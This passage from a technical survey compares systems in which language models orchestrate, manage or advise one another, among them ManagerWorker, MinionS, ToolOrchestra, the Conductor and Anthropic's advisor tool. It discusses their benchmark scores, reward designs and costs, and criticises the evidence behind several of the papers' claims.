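The manager sees only text and can't open the project's files. Liu first tried giving it access, but the team solved at most one of five development tasks. The manager would read a file and wrongly conclude that someone had already fixed the bug. Without access, the team solved two tasks, and with repeated exploration it solved three. Five tasks are too few to show that an orchestrator is better off without tools. The Opus 4.5 orchestrator had no search tools either, but some lead agents in the Opus 5 tests had them and still did well.

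### What ManagerWorker's scores show

Liu compared the full system with each model working alone and with a simpler team in which the worker did the job freely and Sonnet only reviewed the result.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 manages GPT-5-mini (full system) | 124 of 200 | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Sonnet 4.6 only reviews GPT-5-mini's work | 106 of 199 | 53% |
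| GPT-5-mini alone | 101 of 200 | 51% |

The full ManagerWorker system and Sonnet alone are effectively tied, since a difference of four tasks in 200 could easily be chance. Tuning may also have helped ManagerWorker. Liu tested three ways of instructing the worker on 50 tasks and kept the best one, which gives the worker some freedom at first and strict instructions afterwards. The system solved 32 of the 50 tasks this way, compared with 26 under strict instructions throughout and 27 with freedom throughout. If those 50 tasks are among the 200, ManagerWorker solved 92 of the remaining 150 and Sonnet alone solved 91.

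A tie would still be useful if the full system saved money. Liu estimates that it used about a fifth as many Sonnet tokens as Sonnet alone, but bases this on typical prompt and session lengths, not on actual bills.

The improvement over GPT-5-mini alone, from 51% to 62%, is more convincing. The review-only team gained just two points, and Liu concludes that a manager helps mainly by directing the work, not by checking it afterwards. This is plausible, because a review can reject a bad patch without helping the worker find the right file. But the comparison is confounded, because Liu changed the review-only team's prompts partway through the 200 tasks and the full system gave the worker more sessions on each task.

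A further test helps separate the effect of good management from that of extra work. Liu ran the full system on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini in both roles. It solved 21, compared with 32 when Sonnet managed the same worker through the same phases. The all-GPT-5-mini team used slightly more tokens in total, by Liu's estimates, so the gap can't be due to less work and probably reflects the manager's ability. As manager, GPT-5-mini wrote believable plans that named nonexistent files or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker followed them faithfully.

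Liu draws a stronger conclusion from the same test, that a weak manager is worse than none. GPT-5-mini working alone solved 22 of those 50 tasks and the team solved 21, a difference far too small to support that conclusion. In another pair of runs, the same configuration solved five of ten tasks once and four the next time, and Liu warns that results from small samples can vary by ten percentage points.

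Liu's explanation for these results is that developers train today's models to do a whole job alone, so the models are poor at doing half of it. A manager with access to files starts investigating instead of delegating, and a worker with a vague brief may describe what it intends to do instead of doing it. ManagerWorker gets around this by limiting the manager to writing text and having ordinary software decide when each phase ends. The explanation fits the failures, but Liu didn't test it directly by training models to delegate.

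The manager's plans also had gaps because it worked only from reports. One fix in the astronomy package Astropy needed an extra parameter that the plan didn't mention. In one run GPT-5-mini discovered this while writing the code and solved the task, but in another run it didn't and the team failed. A stronger worker might fill such gaps more often.

That possibility is a good reason to try the reverse arrangement, but Liu never put GPT-5-mini in charge of Sonnet. The paper still calls a strong manager with a weak worker essential for software engineering, though the experiment shows only that GPT-5-mini did better under Sonnet than under another copy of itself. Under GPT-5-mini, Sonnet might have noticed that a file in the plan didn't exist and looked for the right one, or it might have followed the bad plan just as closely.

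### A cloud model directing one on a laptop

Some workers are cheap because they run on the user's own computer. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system, like ManagerWorker, that answers questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o, running in the cloud, directed a small local model that could read the document. GPT-4o did not see the full text.

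In the first design, GPT-4o and a small local model exchanged messages until GPT-4o had an answer. This cut the cost of using GPT-4o about 30-fold, but average accuracy fell from 72.4% for GPT-4o alone to 63.0% with the best local model. GPT-4o often gave the small model complicated instructions that covered the whole document. In separate tests on simple extraction tasks, splitting a multi-part instruction into separate requests improved a small model's performance by 56 points, and lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 reduced it by 13%.

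MinionS, the improved version, makes the work easier for the local model by splitting it into small jobs. Suppose a user asks what percentage of a chipmaker's revenue went on depreciation and amortisation in 2015. GPT-4o receives the question but not the annual report. It writes a short program that cuts the report into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. The program runs on the user's computer and can create hundreds of these jobs with fewer than fifteen lines of code.

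The local model runs the jobs in parallel. For each one, it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if the piece contains nothing relevant. The software discards the abstentions and sends the rest to GPT-4o, which calculates the percentage or, if something is missing, writes another round of jobs that might focus on the most promising pages.

| Local model | Local model alone | Free chat with GPT-4o | Jobs written by GPT-4o |
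|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 63.0% | 70.9% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 21.3% | 51.8% | 66.2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 14.0% | 23.6% | 67.6% |

The best team's 70.9% is 97.9% of GPT-4o's own score, and the cost of using GPT-4o fell by a factor of 5.7 on average. By a stricter measure, which starts from the 44.4% that the larger Llama model scored alone, the team closed about 95% of the gap between the two models. The way of delegating made a large difference in the Qwen row, where the same two models scored 23.6% when they chatted and 67.6% when GPT-4o gave Qwen small, separate jobs.

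The worker had to be reasonably capable, as pairs with a 1-billion-parameter local model reached only about half of GPT-4o's score. Narayan and colleagues also tried older models and found that no pair released before July 2024 would have come within 12% of the best frontier model of its time. Changing the orchestrator had a moderate effect. Scores moved by up to seven points when Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, replaced GPT-4o in directing the same 3-billion-parameter worker.

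Splitting the work more finely improved accuracy but increased GPT-4o's input. Raising the number of tasks in a round from one to sixteen improved accuracy by up to 14 points and doubled the input, but accuracy fell beyond sixteen tasks. Cutting the document into 5-page pieces instead of 100-page ones raised accuracy by 11.7 points and multiplied the input by 2.4.

The savings are only in what the user pays for GPT-4o, and leave out the cost of the local model's hardware and electricity. The two models together may also be slower than GPT-4o alone. Narayan and colleagues calculate that in important cases they would take at most five times as long, but didn't measure this in detail. The system also doesn't keep the document private by itself, since the local model sends its findings to the cloud.

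For some of these questions, an ordinary search can replace the worker. On FinanceBench, a test about company reports, Narayan and colleagues used a keyword search to pick out passages for GPT-4o. With 50 or more passages, GPT-4o did better than when it read the whole report. Keyword search suits these questions because the relevant figures are in a few predictable places. Keyword search did worse at summarising novels, where important details can come from anywhere. Another language model rated MinionS's summaries of novels nearly as good as GPT-4o's, and with MinionS, GPT-4o processed about 11,500 tokens instead of 108,000.

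## Small models trained to direct stronger ones

When Liu put GPT-5-mini in charge of a coding team, it wrote believable plans around files that didn't exist. Several research groups have tried to fix this kind of failure by training small models to orchestrate. They train only the orchestrator, which has seven or eight billion parameters, and leave the workers unchanged, so they can use commercial models that outsiders can't retrain as workers.

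In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer hard questions with help from much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They call the trained model Orchestrator-8B.

### How Orchestrator-8B works

Orchestrator-8B works in up to 50 turns and reasons in writing about what to do next before each tool call. Its tools include web search, local document search, a Python interpreter and other language models. In the main tests, these models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B for general questions, plus several models for code and mathematics. Orchestrator-8B calls GPT-5 the same way it calls a search engine, by giving the tool's name and parameters.

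Each tool comes with a short description. To write one for a language model, Su and colleagues run the model on ten training tasks and have another model summarise how it did. The description of Qwen3-32B lists mathematics as a strength and exact chemical names as a weakness.

Orchestrator-8B does all four of the orchestrator's jobs because it reads every result before its next turn. It can try a cheap model first and call GPT-5 only if the reply looks wrong.

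### Rewarding correct answers at a low price

Su and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task many times and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They write $\tau$ for one complete attempt and first record whether it solved the task:

$$r_{\text{outcome}}(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

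They also record the money and time it used, as negative numbers so that less is better:

$$r_{\text{compute}}(\tau) = -\$(\tau), \qquad r_{\text{latency}}(\tau) = -\mathrm{Clock}(\tau).$$

These three values go into a list $M^\tau$, along with the number of times the attempt called each tool. Cents, minutes and calls have different scales, so the system rescales every entry to run from 0 for the lowest value in the batch of attempts to 1 for the highest. A second list, $P$, holds the user's preferences, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each entry. The reward is

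$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M^\tau_{\text{normalized}} \cdot P & \text{if } \tau \text{ solves the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose attempts at a question cost between 5 and 25 cents, and some of them fail. A correct attempt costing 10 cents scores 1 for its outcome and (25 − 10) / (25 − 5) = 0.75 for its cost. If the user weights correctness at 1, cost at 0.4 and everything else at 0, the reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A correct attempt costing 25 cents gets a reward of 1. A wrong attempt gets 0 whatever it cost, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up early.

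Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{R(\tau) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Attempts with a positive $A$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A$ become less likely.

Users can state which tools they want in the preference list. In one example, an employee has confidential information on a company server and wants to avoid outside services. The list gives a weight of 1 to local search and to two open models that the company could host itself, and 0 to everything else. Correct attempts get a higher reward when they call the preferred tools more often, so training could encourage needless calls.

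### Invented databases as practice

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that software can check, and few existing tasks require an agent to use many tools. Su and colleagues therefore generated 4,063 such tasks, called ToolScale, and combined them with an existing set of reasoning questions.

For each of ten domains, such as medicine, travel and finance, a language model generates a database and a set of functions for reading and changing it. The model then proposes something a user might want and turns it into a specific task with the correct function calls. Another model makes the task harder, for example by adding constraints. Su and colleagues discard a task if its supposedly correct calls produce an error, if models fail it eight times in a row, or if an agent could solve it by doing nothing.

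An attempt succeeds if the model works on the right database entries, leaves the database in the right state and gives the user the information they need. The available tools and their prices vary between tasks, so the model can't rely on GPT-5 being available or costing the same each time.

### Orchestrator-8B against GPT-5

Su and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. They used the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many subjects. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require facts from two to 15 Wikipedia articles. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for telecom companies, shops and airlines.

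| Model in charge | What it could call | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question, HLE and FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nothing | 23.4% | 66.3% | – | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary tools and other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Ordinary tools and other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents |
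| Orchestrator-8B | Ordinary tools and other models | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents |

In the headline comparison on HLE, the small orchestrator scored 37.1% and GPT-5 scored 35.1%. GPT-5 had search, code and the benchmark's own functions but couldn't call other models, so this is close to a worker-alone baseline. It is also the harder of the two possible baselines to beat, because GPT-5's score fell to 21.2% when it could call other models. In that setup, it called GPT-5-mini an average of 5.6 times per task and a second copy of itself 2.7 times.

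Orchestrator-8B leads GPT-5 with ordinary tools by only 2.0 points in accuracy on HLE, 2.3 on FRAMES (about 19 questions) and 2.5 on τ²-Bench. A lay summary of *ToolOrchestra* for the ICML machine-learning conference claims a "wide margin" on FRAMES and τ²-Bench, but this is true only of the comparison with the GPT-5 that could call other models. On τ²-Bench, OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, which would put it ahead of Orchestrator-8B, but Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce that figure and used their own measurement of 77.7%.

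The difference in cost is much larger. Orchestrator-8B cost less than a third as much as GPT-5 with ordinary tools on HLE and FRAMES, and about a third as much on τ²-Bench (10.3 cents against 31.3). On HLE and FRAMES it took 8.2 minutes per question, against 19.8 for GPT-5. Su and colleagues also reran HLE with limits of between 10 and 100 turns, and Orchestrator-8B outscored GPT-5 at every level of spending.

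Orchestrator-8B saved money mostly by calling GPT-5 less. Across the three benchmarks, it made an average of 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5 (about a fifth of all its calls), 1.7 to GPT-5-mini, 1.3 to Qwen3-32B, and 3.3 to search or run code. It called GPT-5 more often in the customer-service conversations, in about 40% of steps.

### What the untrained model did

Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make Orchestrator-8B. The untrained Qwen3-8B in the table had the same tools as Orchestrator-8B and a prompt with instructions for orchestrating. It scored lower than GPT-5 with ordinary tools on all three benchmarks and cost only 9% less, largely because it called GPT-5 six times per task.

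In a pilot test on 300 HLE problems, Su and colleagues told models to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, and GPT-5 chose itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%. Neither model's choices seemed to depend on what a particular question needed.

Training raised the small model's scores by 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut its costs by two-thirds. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a small model can learn to orchestrate, because the orchestrator's size and the available workers stayed the same. Even before training, Qwen3-8B did better than GPT-5 when both could call the other models. GPT-5 is far better at answering questions, but it was the worse orchestrator because it tended to delegate to a weaker model.

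The evidence that Orchestrator-8B follows users' preferences is less clear. On HLE questions with an added preference, the model scored 46.7, against 40.2 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 25.3 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. But a wrong answer scores zero, so a more accurate model scores higher even if it follows preferences no better.

### AOrchestra and learning from the worker

ToolOrchestra's model learned by trial and error. *AOrchestra* used a quicker method, training a small orchestrator to imitate a stronger one. Each time its orchestrator delegates, it specifies the worker's instruction, background information, tools and model.

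The experiments on the 165 questions of GAIA's validation set include the same worker under three orchestrators.

| Orchestrator | Worker | Correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash | 49.09% | $0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini-3-Flash | 56.97% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Gemini-3-Flash | 68.48% | $0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Flash | 80.00% | $0.79 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.87% | $0.14 |

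With the untrained Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, the system scored nearly eight points higher than Gemini-3-Flash working alone in a very simple loop of reasoning and acting, at five times the cost. In OpenHands, a more developed software framework for agents, Gemini-3-Flash answered 66.06% of the same questions correctly without an orchestrator. The untrained orchestrator scored nine points lower than that, and the fine-tuned one scored 2.4 points higher, a gain of four questions.

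The researchers fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B orchestrator and left the Gemini-3-Flash worker unchanged. They had Gemini-3-Flash orchestrate practice tasks, collected 2,000 records of its decisions, and trained Qwen3-8B to make the same ones. The small model therefore learned to orchestrate from the model it would later direct. Iterated amplification reverses the direction of imitation by training a stand-in to copy the weak overseer.

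After training, Qwen3-8B made 56% more attempts on its tasks, which helps explain why its cost nearly doubled. It was then only 14% cheaper than Gemini-3-Flash as an orchestrator, and 11.5 points less accurate. In the last row, Gemini-3-Flash directs DeepSeek-V3.2, and this team matched the trained Qwen3-8B's accuracy at about a fifth of the cost. The team is strong-over-weak, since Gemini-3-Flash scores slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 when each works alone in the simple loop.

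The orchestrator in this system chooses what to tell the worker. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, workers got 86% right with only an instruction, 84% with the whole history, and 96% with a selection of relevant background. A separate reviewer model helps the orchestrator judge the work by reading each worker's record and summarising the main points.

### Sakana AI's Conductor

The Japanese company Sakana AI trained a small model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to write its whole plan before any worker starts (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). A plan has up to five steps, and each step specifies a subtask in plain language, a worker to do it, and which earlier results that worker may see.

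The Conductor told one worker to devise an efficient algorithm for a programming problem about counting certain sections of an array. It told a second worker, which could see the first worker's answer, to implement the algorithm in Python. The output of the last step goes straight to the user.

The Conductor therefore splits and assigns the work but never sees the results, so it doesn't judge or combine them. It can add a step in which a worker verifies the results, and it learned to do this during training. This arrangement suits a weak orchestrator because it never has to evaluate work it couldn't have done itself.

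A plan earns a reward of 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. The reward doesn't depend on cost. Nielsen and colleagues trained the model on 960 problems using two graphics processors. Its workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models.

The Conductor was tested under two conditions. In one, every worker could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer and had its reasoning set to the minimum. In the other, workers could reason for as long as their providers allowed. The table gives the highest score that any worker achieved alone on each benchmark.

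| Benchmark | Best worker, little reasoning | Conductor, little reasoning | Best worker, full reasoning | Conductor, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 85.3 | 89.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 46.7 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.5 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 39.6 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 87.5 |
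| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 64.3 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8 | 37.8 | 37.5 | 37.9 |

The Conductor came first on every benchmark, whether the workers' reasoning was limited or full, but its lead depended heavily on how long they could reason. With full reasoning, the lead was never more than 2.7 points. On AIME25, it fell from 20 points to 2.5, which is less than one of the 30 questions. It seems that a strong worker, given time, can do for itself much of what the Conductor added when reasoning was limited.

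Extra work alone doesn't explain the Conductor's results with limited reasoning. Nielsen and colleagues let each worker revise its answer up to five times, or write answers five times as long with reasoning still at the minimum. Across the four benchmarks in that test, the best worker, Gemini 2.5 Pro with longer answers, scored 67.6, while the Conductor scored 72.4.

Some of the Conductor's advantage comes from giving models different roles. In its best programming plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 designed the solution and GPT-5 wrote the final code. Early in training, the Conductor tried GPT-5 as the planner, which worked much less well. On some BigCodeBench questions, GPT-5 didn't follow the required format when it did the final check, and the Conductor succeeded by giving that check to a much smaller model.

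A 3-billion-parameter version learned to choose the same workers as the 7-billion-parameter one but scored lower on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better instructions. If they are right, writing good instructions takes more ability than picking the right worker, and an orchestrator can be too small to write them well.

The Conductor costs less than some ways of spending more on a strong model, but more than asking the model once. On MMLU it cost 0.9 cents per question, against 1.38 cents for asking GPT-5 five times and taking the most common answer. One GPT-5 answer would cost about a fifth as much as five, or 0.28 cents, so the Conductor raised the score from 89.8 to 93.1 at roughly three times the cost of a single answer.

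In an extended version, the Conductor can select itself as a worker. It then receives the previous answer and either accepts it or writes a new plan, so this version does judge answers. This raised its BigCodeBench score with limited reasoning from 37.8 to 40.0. When GPT-5 did badly on that benchmark, the Conductor shifted work to Claude and Gemini.

### Designing the workflow once

A small model can also direct a stronger one without taking part in individual questions. In *Weak-for-Strong*, Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write a Python program that calls a stronger model. The program then handles every question of a given kind.

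To design a program, the small model goes through a loop of up to ten rounds:

1. It studies the task and any earlier programs, then writes a new one.
2. The software runs the program, with the strong model doing the work, on practice questions with known answers.
3. The small model gets back the program's accuracy and some of the questions it got wrong, and tries to improve it.

If $v_i$ is the accuracy in round $i$, the reward for that round is

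$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_i \text{ is higher than in every earlier round} \\ 0.5 & \text{if } v_i \text{ is only higher than in the round before} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the starting program gets 60% right and the next three get 70%, 65% and 68%. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. Training ran on two graphics processors (GPUs) and used one GPU-hour in total.

For a set of mathematics problems in many languages, the small model designed a program that has the strong model translate each problem into English and write several Python solutions. The program runs the solutions and takes the most common result. If the code fails, the program has the strong model solve the problem directly.

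| Benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as worker | GPT-4o-mini with five examples | Program by the untrained small model | Program by the trained small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM Hard (arithmetic problems with large numbers) | 43.0 | 60.6 | 76.6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 37.4 | 39.8 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 87.8 | 92.7 | 95.4 |

The small model wasn't trained on GPQA or HumanEval, so it had learned something more general than how to solve one benchmark. In a separate test on two sets of mathematics problems, it designed better programs than GPT-4o, which hadn't been trained for the task.

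Much of the large gain on GSM Hard probably comes from running code. The small model's programs could use Python, which is well suited to arithmetic with large numbers, while GPT-4o-mini on its own had to do the calculations in text. A fair baseline would have let GPT-4o-mini run code too.

The known answers also make the small model's job much easier, because it can rely on the practice score to tell good work from bad. This approach works for a company that has thousands of similar questions and knows some of the answers, but not for a single open-ended project. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their workers weren't the strongest models available, that a wider gap in ability might cause new problems, and that long agent tasks may need a different method.

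### Small models that guard private data

Privacy is another reason to put a small model in charge. In MinionS, the cloud model directed the local one, and the local model's findings went to the cloud. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles. A model on the user's computer handles the request and decides what to ask a stronger commercial model over the internet. For example, if someone wants help with a letter about a medical bill, the local model could ask for a general letter disputing a charge and fill in the name and diagnosis itself.

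Li and colleagues tested this on real requests to chatbots that contained personal information. They used software to search for prompts that worked well, rather than training the local model. Their best version kept response quality high for 85.5% of requests and limited leakage of private information to 7.5%, but its answers were still considerably worse overall than those of the commercial models.

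Here the orchestrator is in charge because the user trusts it with private information that the worker shouldn't see. This is closer to amplification's reason for using a weak overseer than saving money is. But the user trusts the orchestrator because it runs locally, and it can still make poor decisions about what to reveal. It has to remove private details while keeping what the strong model needs for the task.

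### When the workers change

AI companies replace their models often, so a trained orchestrator may soon have to direct workers it wasn't trained with. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Wu and Lu (2026) argue that systems like the Conductor are bad at this because they learn how to divide work and which worker to choose as a single skill. For example, what the Conductor learned about GPT-5's weakness as a planner no longer helps once GPT-5 is replaced.

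Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor extra training in which the available workers varied from question to question. Using only open models, it then beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, with reasoning limited. But all those open models had been in its original pool, so the test shows that the Conductor can work when some workers are missing, but doesn't show that it can use new ones.

In a harder test of ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and the other language models with ones that Orchestrator-8B hadn't trained with, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and gave Orchestrator-8B descriptions of the new models.

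| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator-8B with the new models | 22.0% | 73.8% | 48.8% | 34.8 cents |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with the new models | 12.6% | 34.9% | 38.3% | 37.9 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with ordinary tools | 19.8% | 63.5% | 46.0% | 76.2 cents |

With new workers, Orchestrator-8B still performed much better than its untrained version, and it beat Claude Opus 4.1 working alone at less than half the cost. But it cost only 8% less than the untrained version, whereas with familiar workers it had cost a third as much. It seems to have kept its general skill at using other models but lost much of its ability to judge when a cheap one would be good enough. Changing the familiar models' prices barely affected its scores.

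An orchestrator trained with weak workers can also direct stronger ones. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter orchestrator with workers built on the same small model, then gave it GPT-5-mini workers without further training. The orchestrator sets one intermediate goal at a time, splits it into subtasks and uses the results to choose the next goal. With the new workers, its GAIA score rose from 20.5 to 45.7, while GPT-5-mini working alone with the same tools scored 29.1.

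Other trained orchestrators also handled the stronger workers well, and MAS-Orchestra reached 43.1. But the comparison with GPT-5-mini alone may have the same weakness as the Conductor's tests with little reasoning. GPT-5-mini scored only 40.1 on AIME25 when it answered directly, which suggests that it was also allowed little reasoning.

Adding a worker can lower an orchestrator's performance if it has learned to choose from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues tried adding a third worker and adding more detail about each worker's abilities. Their orchestrator, which reads a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools, improved both times. MasRouter, an earlier system that learns to pick from preset models and team structures, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points.

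Profiles and descriptions help only if they are accurate, so Wu and Lu test the workers directly. Their planner divides the task without knowing who is available. A separate program, the matcher, then assigns the workers, using their results on a fixed set of short test tasks. It estimates how well worker $w$ would do on subtask $s$ as

$$\hat{u}_w(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\, o_{w,j},$$

where $o_{w,j}$ is 1 if the worker passed test $j$ and 0 if it failed, and $\alpha_j(s)$ is larger when test $j$ resembles the subtask. The weights add up to 1. If three tests have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a worker passed the first and the last, its estimate is 0.7.

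Before the planner chooses a method for a subtask, the matcher gives it an estimate of the best worker's strength and of whether others could succeed where that worker fails, without identifying any of them. The planner can then give the subtask to one worker, or have several debate it or review each other's answers.

A new model can be added to the pool after taking the tests once. Wu and Lu report that their system remained effective with an entirely new pool, without retraining. The tests can miss a skill that none of them resemble, so the matcher also adjusts its estimates as real tasks succeed or fail. It learns slowly from these results because the outcome of a whole task doesn't show which worker was responsible.

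## Cheap models that do the work and consult a stronger one

The small orchestrators described so far send parts of a task to stronger models. A cheap model can also do the whole task itself and get only advice from a stronger one. Anthropic has offered this since April 2026 through its advisor tool, which at launch let Claude Sonnet or Haiku consult Claude Opus partway through a task.

*Advisor* (Avilla, 2026) describes the problem the tool is meant to solve. An agent running on a mid-priced model saves money until it reaches the one decision that needs better judgement, and by then it has committed to an approach.

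### How a consultation works

In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model runs the task from start to finish, calling tools and reading the results. Anthropic calls it the executor, but unlike the executor in a planner–executor team, it doesn't need anyone else's plan to begin. A consultation has four steps:

1. The working model calls the advisor tool. It chooses the moment, but the call is empty, so it doesn't write a question.
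2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full transcript, including the instructions, the task and every tool result so far.
3. The advisor replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens. It can't use tools and writes nothing for the user.
4. The working model reads the advice and carries on.

One example in Anthropic's *Advisor tool* is a program that runs many jobs at once and has to shut down cleanly. The tricky part, according to the advisor, is the unfinished jobs. Its advice is to close the queue of new work first and then wait for those jobs to finish.

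Sending the whole transcript means the weak model doesn't have to write a brief, which managers in other systems often did badly. But the advisor receives only what the working model has found. If the cause of a bug is in a file that the working model never opened, the advisor can't open that file to check.

Developers can't always check the advice. When the advisor is the newest Opus model, the server encrypts the advisor's reply so that only the working model can read it. As the advisor, Opus 4.8 returns plain text.

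### Which models can advise which

An advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises, and no weaker than Sonnet 4.6. As of December 2026, Anthropic accepted fifteen models as advisors, including its Fable and Mythos models. Its Haiku and Sonnet models could consult the advisors listed below.

| Working model | Advisors it can consult |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.6 | All fifteen: Haiku 5.5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
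| Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5 | The same list without Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5; Opus 5 and 5.5; Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |

Haiku 5.5 can advise Sonnet 5, although Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest model family. Equally capable models can also advise each other, but Anthropic finds the benefit shrinks as the two models get closer in ability.

### Scores with and without an advisor

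Anthropic's launch tests used Opus 4.6 as the advisor. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher and cost 11.9% less per task with the advisor than alone. Some later accounts mistakenly give the saving as relative to Opus. Sonnet also scored higher and cost less with the advisor on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

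The programming result doesn't isolate the effect of the advice. Sonnet reasoned at length before acting when it worked alone, but when Sonnet had an advisor, Anthropic switched this reasoning off and added an extra prompt. Some of the saving may come from the missing reasoning. The other two benchmarks don't have this problem because reasoning was off in every run.

Haiku 4.5 improved much more, from 19.7% on BrowseComp alone to 41.2% with the advisor. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone. Anthropic says the pair's score was 29% below Sonnet's, which would put Sonnet at about 58%.

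Each pair beat its weaker model, but whether either pair harnessed Opus depends on how Opus does alone. Anthropic claims "near Opus-level intelligence", but the text of its announcement gives no score or cost for Opus alone, and it recommends that developers compare the pairs with Opus themselves. Haiku with an advisor almost certainly does worse than Opus alone on BrowseComp, since even Sonnet alone did much better than that pair. Whether Sonnet with an advisor also falls short of Opus is an open question.

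### How adding a dearer model can lower the bill

Lehrburger (2026) points out in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* that a model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it finishes in fewer turns. Good advice can also help a cheaper model finish in fewer turns. An agent rereads its conversation on every turn, so each unnecessary search or failed fix adds a turn and gives the agent more to reread on every later one.

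Lehrburger lists Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Opus 5 at $5 and $25. Suppose Sonnet consults Opus early, when the transcript is 10,000 tokens long, and Opus writes 1,600 tokens, including its reasoning. The consultation costs 9 cents: 5 for Opus to read the transcript and 4 for it to reply. Later in the task, when the transcript has grown to 40,000 tokens, a turn in which Sonnet writes 500 tokens costs 8.5 cents, so the advice pays for itself if it saves two of those turns.

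The advice has to save more turns to pay for itself if Sonnet's history is cached. A prompt cache stores the processed part of a conversation, and rereading it costs a tenth of the normal price. Each of Sonnet's turns then costs about 1.3 cents, so the advice has to save seven turns. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) explains that each cache works with only one model, so Opus can't use Sonnet's. If Sonnet first consulted Opus when the transcript was 100,000 tokens long, the advice would cost 54 cents, as much as about 22 of Sonnet's cached turns at that length.

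Developers could also save money by using the strong model alone and having it reason less. In one of Martin's examples, Claude Fable 5.1 on low effort matched the older Fable 5 on high effort at a third of the cost, partly because its cache reads were cheaper. Opus on low effort is therefore another baseline that Sonnet with an advisor ought to beat.

### Who is in charge

The advisor strategy only partly inverts strong-over-weak orchestration, though Anthropic presents it as the inverse. Like a weak orchestrator, the cheap model decides when to consult the strong one, what to do with the reply and when the task is finished. But it also does the work itself, while the strong model only advises.

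| | Strong-over-weak | Advisor | Weak-over-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the final say** | Strong model | Weak model | Weak model |
| **Who plans** | Strong model | Weak model, with advice from the strong one | Weak model |
| **Who carries out the work** | Weak model | Weak model | Strong model |

A model isn't an advisor just because it can't act. Liu's manager couldn't act either, but it still directed the worker.

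The arrangement also differs from iterated amplification, in which the overseer supplies the judgement. Here, the model doing the work gathers the facts itself and relies on its advisor for judgement.

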